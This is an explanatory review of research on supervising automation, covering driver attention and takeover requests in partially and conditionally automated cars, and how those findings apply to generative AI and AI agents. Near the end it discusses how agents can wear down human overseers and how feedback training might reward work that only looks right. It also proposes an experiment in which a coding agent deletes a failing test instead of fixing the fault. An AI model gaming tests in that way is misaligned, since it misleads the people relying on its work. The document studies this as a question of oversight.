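SAE International's scale for automated driving runs from 0 (manual) to 5 (full automation). At level 2, partial automation, the car controls its own steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever necessary, with or without a warning. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may read or play a game, provided she can take over when the car signals her to. Researchers call this signal a takeover request.

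In normal driving, a level 3 car may steer and brake no more than a level 2 car does. The main difference is that the driver has to notice trouble at level 2, while the car has to notice it at level 3. Level 3 cars are designed to let the driver look away from the road, so a long look away, such as ten seconds at a phone, is evidence of complacency only at level 2.

Drivers may not know which level of automation they are using. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson found that people in a car with several levels could not distinguish them clearly, and that this affected how they responded to the car. Pilots have the same kind of confusion with autopilot modes. A driver who thinks the car is at level 3 when it is at level 2 will wait for a takeover request that may never come.

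### Glances, side activities and workload

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared manual driving with level 2 automation. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the outcome was higher with the automation on.

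| Outcome | Independent samples | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Partial automation made almost no difference to drivers' workload on average, and the uncertainty range includes only small effects. When drivers had a second task in both modes, they rated manual driving as more demanding than partially automated driving, by 0.58 standard deviations. Without a second task, their ratings of the two modes did not differ significantly.

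In many studies, drivers also had to respond to a signal every few seconds, and they were slightly slower with the automation on. Researchers usually take slow responses as a sign of high workload, but a driver who has mentally disengaged may also respond slowly. The slower responses don't show whether supervising the car was harder than driving it or so easy that drivers' attention lapsed.

The evidence is best for drivers looking away from the road. The effect did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that researchers had left null results unpublished. But a difference in standard deviations doesn't show how dangerous the glances were. US government guidelines treat a task as distracting if it takes a driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 63 metres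 in two seconds. An increase of half a standard deviation could come from a few two-second glances or from many shorter, harmless ones.

Drivers can also use the attention that automation frees to anticipate events. In one of the simulator studies, people with partial automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what would happen next.

Vasta and Biondi conclude that drivers do more side activities, such as texting or using the radio, under partial automation, but the evidence is weaker than the average suggests. The result comes mostly from three simulator samples, and there were signs that some null results had gone unpublished. Their figures for real roads are compatible with no difference.

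Being used to automation may affect drivers' attention more than the automation alone. In two of the road studies, drivers who were already used to level 2 systems gave more attention to side activities when the system was on. This is consistent with complacency, but people who choose such cars may already differ from other drivers.

### Feeling aware and reacting late

These outcomes are not the same as situation awareness (SA), because a driver can look at the road without taking it in, or glance away and still know where the other cars are.

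George Nasser, Ben Morrison and their colleagues at Macquarie University came closer to measuring SA in an experiment that Downes describes. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation, and rated their own SA. They met both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprising ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. With automation, drivers rated their SA higher but travelled significantly farther before reacting to either kind of hazard. The university's article reports the direction of the effect, but it gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so readers can't judge how important the effect is.

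Tesla drivers interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* also said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot on, because they could look around more. The researchers warned that the drivers' real awareness may have been lower, and drivers' self-ratings of SA are no more reliable than controllers'.

A late reaction doesn't prove low SA either. A driver may see the pedestrian at once and wait a moment to find out whether the car will brake. Nasser attributes the gap between ratings and reactions to inaccurate mental models of the automation, which could cause this kind of waiting. If so, the driver understands the road but misjudges what the car will do, and a display that drew her attention to pedestrians would not help much.

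Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, made such waiting less likely by telling drivers that the car could not detect hazards. At the University of Leeds, 48 regular drivers each completed four simulated drives through a town, two by hand and two with level 2 automation and their hands off the wheel. Each drive had six events: three in which a pedestrian or car moved into the driver's path, and three in which it stopped short.

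When driving by hand, most participants reacted before the event had become a real hazard. With the automation on, they tended to react afterwards.

The instructions may explain part of this difference. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and it held the car at 30 miles an hour. A manual driver who saw a pedestrian near the kerb could ease off the accelerator as a precaution, but a driver using the automation had to switch it off to slow down. She therefore had a reason to wait until she was sure the pedestrian was a hazard, even if she had seen the pedestrian just as early.

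Lee and colleagues report that earlier simulator studies found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and level 2 driving. In one of these studies, people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall they did about as well in both modes, but their performance declined faster with the automation on, with more false alarms and a weaker ability to tell hazards from harmless events. This suggests that their vigilance was failing. Failing vigilance explains the Macquarie result less easily, because its six-kilometre drive would take only six minutes at 60 kilometres an hour.

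### After a takeover request

At level 3, the car alerts the driver when she has to take over, so she doesn't need to notice the problem first. Researchers instead measure how long she takes to drive normally again.

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, had 20 people make two half-hour drives in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. While the car drove itself, they answered trivia questions on a tablet and were promised a $15 bonus for a high score. The car signaled them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event such as a sharp curve or a slow vehicle ahead. After they physically took control, their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal.

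In a test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues describe, drivers responded to an urgent request in a little over two seconds. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which drivers who had been looking elsewhere needed about seven seconds to regain SA. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a driver can have her hands on the wheel several seconds before she understands the traffic, and that her control of the car takes even longer to settle. With five or ten seconds' warning, she would have to deal with the event before her control had settled.

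At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 470 to 780 metres in 15 to 25 seconds. The trivia questions may have caused as much of the delay as the automation did, since everyone answered them in both drives. It is therefore unclear whether people fall out of the loop because the car does the driving or because they are busy with something else. The difference hardly matters to a car maker, because level 3 is meant to let drivers do other things.

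The simulated car always issued a request when it needed help. In what Chen, Wang and He (2026) call a silent failure, the car misses a hazard or plans a path that conflicts with one, but it keeps driving and issues no request. A level 3 driver who is reading has almost no chance of noticing this. At level 2, drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it, according to a study that Lee and colleagues cite. The pilots who had their hands on the control column when ice built up had a similar advantage.

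That comparison is unusual because it varies the driver's involvement within one level of automation. Most of the driving studies here compare manual driving with a single automated system, so they have the same limits as other all-or-nothing experiments. Vasta and Biondi found only one study that compared manual driving with level 3 on real roads. The driving evidence supports the claim that drivers who supervise a car look away more and may react later, but it can't show whether they get steadily worse as the car does more.

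### Can untrained people learn to supervise a car?

Nasser thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to train whenever they buy a car with new features, and wants designers to solve the problem with displays that continuously show the system's status and limits. This is again an argument for transparency, and it carries the same risk that a driver watches the display instead of the road.

However, training does not have to be a course with an instructor. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) reported that online training gave drivers better mental models and improved their behaviour. A car maker could require similar training before the automation will switch on. It is less clear whether drivers would still remember the training when the car met its first unusual situation, perhaps years later.

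### Were the earlier findings about trained operators?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has brought automation to far more people than cars have. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue that this use of automation goes beyond anything researchers in the field have studied. Nearly a billion people use such systems, mostly without training and for tasks of every kind. They write that the classic effects, including the lumberjack effect, were "established exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains", and conclude that nobody knows whether these effects will persist, grow or change with generative AI.

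Jamieson and Skraaning counted 14 student-only experiments among the 18 behind the best-known estimate of the lumberjack effect, so most of the 18 did not test "trained operators" if that means professionals. Pak and colleagues worry that the evidence comes from experts and may not apply to novices, but these samples give much more reason to worry that it may not apply to experts.

The premise is more accurate if it means that participants had learned the task. Griffiths and colleagues' students practised air traffic control by hand for half an hour before getting any automation. That is little practice for a controller, but more than many people get before they ask an AI system for legal advice. Vasta and Biondi report that researchers recruited most participants in driving studies through advertisements online or at universities, so these were ordinary people who knew how to drive but had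 no special training in supervising a car.

This difference limits what the lumberjack effect can predict. Suppose a woman who reads no Portuguese has an AI system translate a letter. If the system fails, she can't translate the letter herself, so her return-to-manual performance is zero at every degree of automation and can't get worse. Her risk is that she won't notice a wrong translation. That puts her closer to the pilots who received wrong advice about ice than to the students who took over from a system that had stopped.

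The second half of the premise, about bounded domains, is sound. In the experiments, the automation did one job, the experimenters knew the right answer, and people could learn from one conflict what to expect of the next. A general AI system gives its users much less basis for that. Suppose 90 of a person's 100 requests are of a kind that the system gets right 99% of the time, and the other ten are of a kind it gets right only 60% of the time. It will make

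90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.9

errors on average, and she will see a system that is right about 95% of the time. If she knows which ten requests are the difficult ones and checks those, she can catch four of the 4.9 errors. If she checks ten answers at random, she can expect to catch about half of one error. An air traffic controller can learn which cases are difficult because her software always does the same job. The person with the AI system has to learn it again for each new kind of request.

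How much generative AI automates depends on how someone uses it as well as on the product. It can automate all four stages at once, from gathering information to specifying an action, as Pak and colleagues say it does, but users can hand over less. In Shen and Tamkin's study, some programmers had the AI assistant write all their code, while others with the same assistant only asked it about concepts. Products also differ. A chatbot that drafts an email leaves the user to send it, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, may send it.

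The online experiments on nutrition choices, income predictions and AI-made diagrams all tested untrained users. They measured learning, accuracy or reliance, but not whether people knew what the system was doing while it worked.

### What researchers infer about AI agents

That knowledge matters most with agents, because an agent can delete files or make a payment before anyone has read its output. In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them. Their position paper cites other people's studies as evidence.

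Part of that case comes from people who work with agents. A user has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee their consequences while the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than she can read them. Users who get many approval requests report that they stop paying close attention to them. In a study of experienced developers supervising coding agents, some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

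Other parts are analogies. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that people who supervise agents lose SA on research into earlier kinds of automation, and on Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they need to step in. The analogy is reasonable, since the developers' shortcuts resemble complacency. But the earlier research on SA had mixed results, as have trials of how AI assistance affects skill.

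The paper's summary of its argument, "oversight degrades the overseer", also combines two processes. A developer who no longer writes code may lose skill because the agent does the writing, even if someone else oversees the agent. Practice without the agent would help with this. A developer who has to approve an action every minute may lose concentration because of the overseeing itself, and fewer approval requests would help.

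Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments and displays that help users regain situation awareness. They want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. The pauses have to be rare, or users will click through them. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's feedback, so if users approve work they haven't checked, training could reward the systems for work that only looks right.

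*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) applies the lumberjack effect directly to AI agents, citing the 2014 meta-analysis and Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment. For trained military staff, the effect is a disputed prediction.

Its example of three cooperating agents is more useful because it shows something that a supervisor of agents would need to know and a controller would not. One agent plans supplies, another plans a strike and a third plans intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three rest on different assumptions about the forces' positions and the timetable. An officer who checks the plans one by one will approve all of them. To find the fault, she has to compare these assumptions, which may not appear in any of the results she receives.

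### Measuring what supervisors of agents know

An experiment on the central question would vary an agent's autonomy and test its supervisors' SA. In a related study, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff watched a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They followed the scene on screens, through a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, or with both. They rated their SA lower and their workload higher with the drone, which had 14 possible sources of danger around it, compared with eight for the car. They rated their SA higher with the vest than with the screens alone.

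The vehicles' autonomy stayed the same throughout, so these results concern displays. The SA scores also came from SART, the self-rating questionnaire. Participants gave higher ratings with the vest even when the screens were off and they couldn't see the scene. These ratings can't show whether participants knew better where the danger was, though they may well have.

The freeze method used with pilots and controllers would work well for studying people who supervise AI agents. Researchers could give programmers the same coding agent in three versions: one that suggests changes, one that makes each change after approval, and one that makes all the changes and reports at the end. At each freeze, they would ask the programmers which files the agent had changed (perception), why a test that had failed was now passing (comprehension), and what the agent would do next (projection). Later the agent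 would make one mistake without warning, such as deleting a test instead of fixing the fault that made it fail.

The same experiment would also test the argument about untrained users if half of the participants could do the work themselves and half could not. The experts might notice the deleted test and repair the program, while the novices could at most notice it. Researchers would learn whether novices are more likely to notice it when the agent leaves them more of the decisions.
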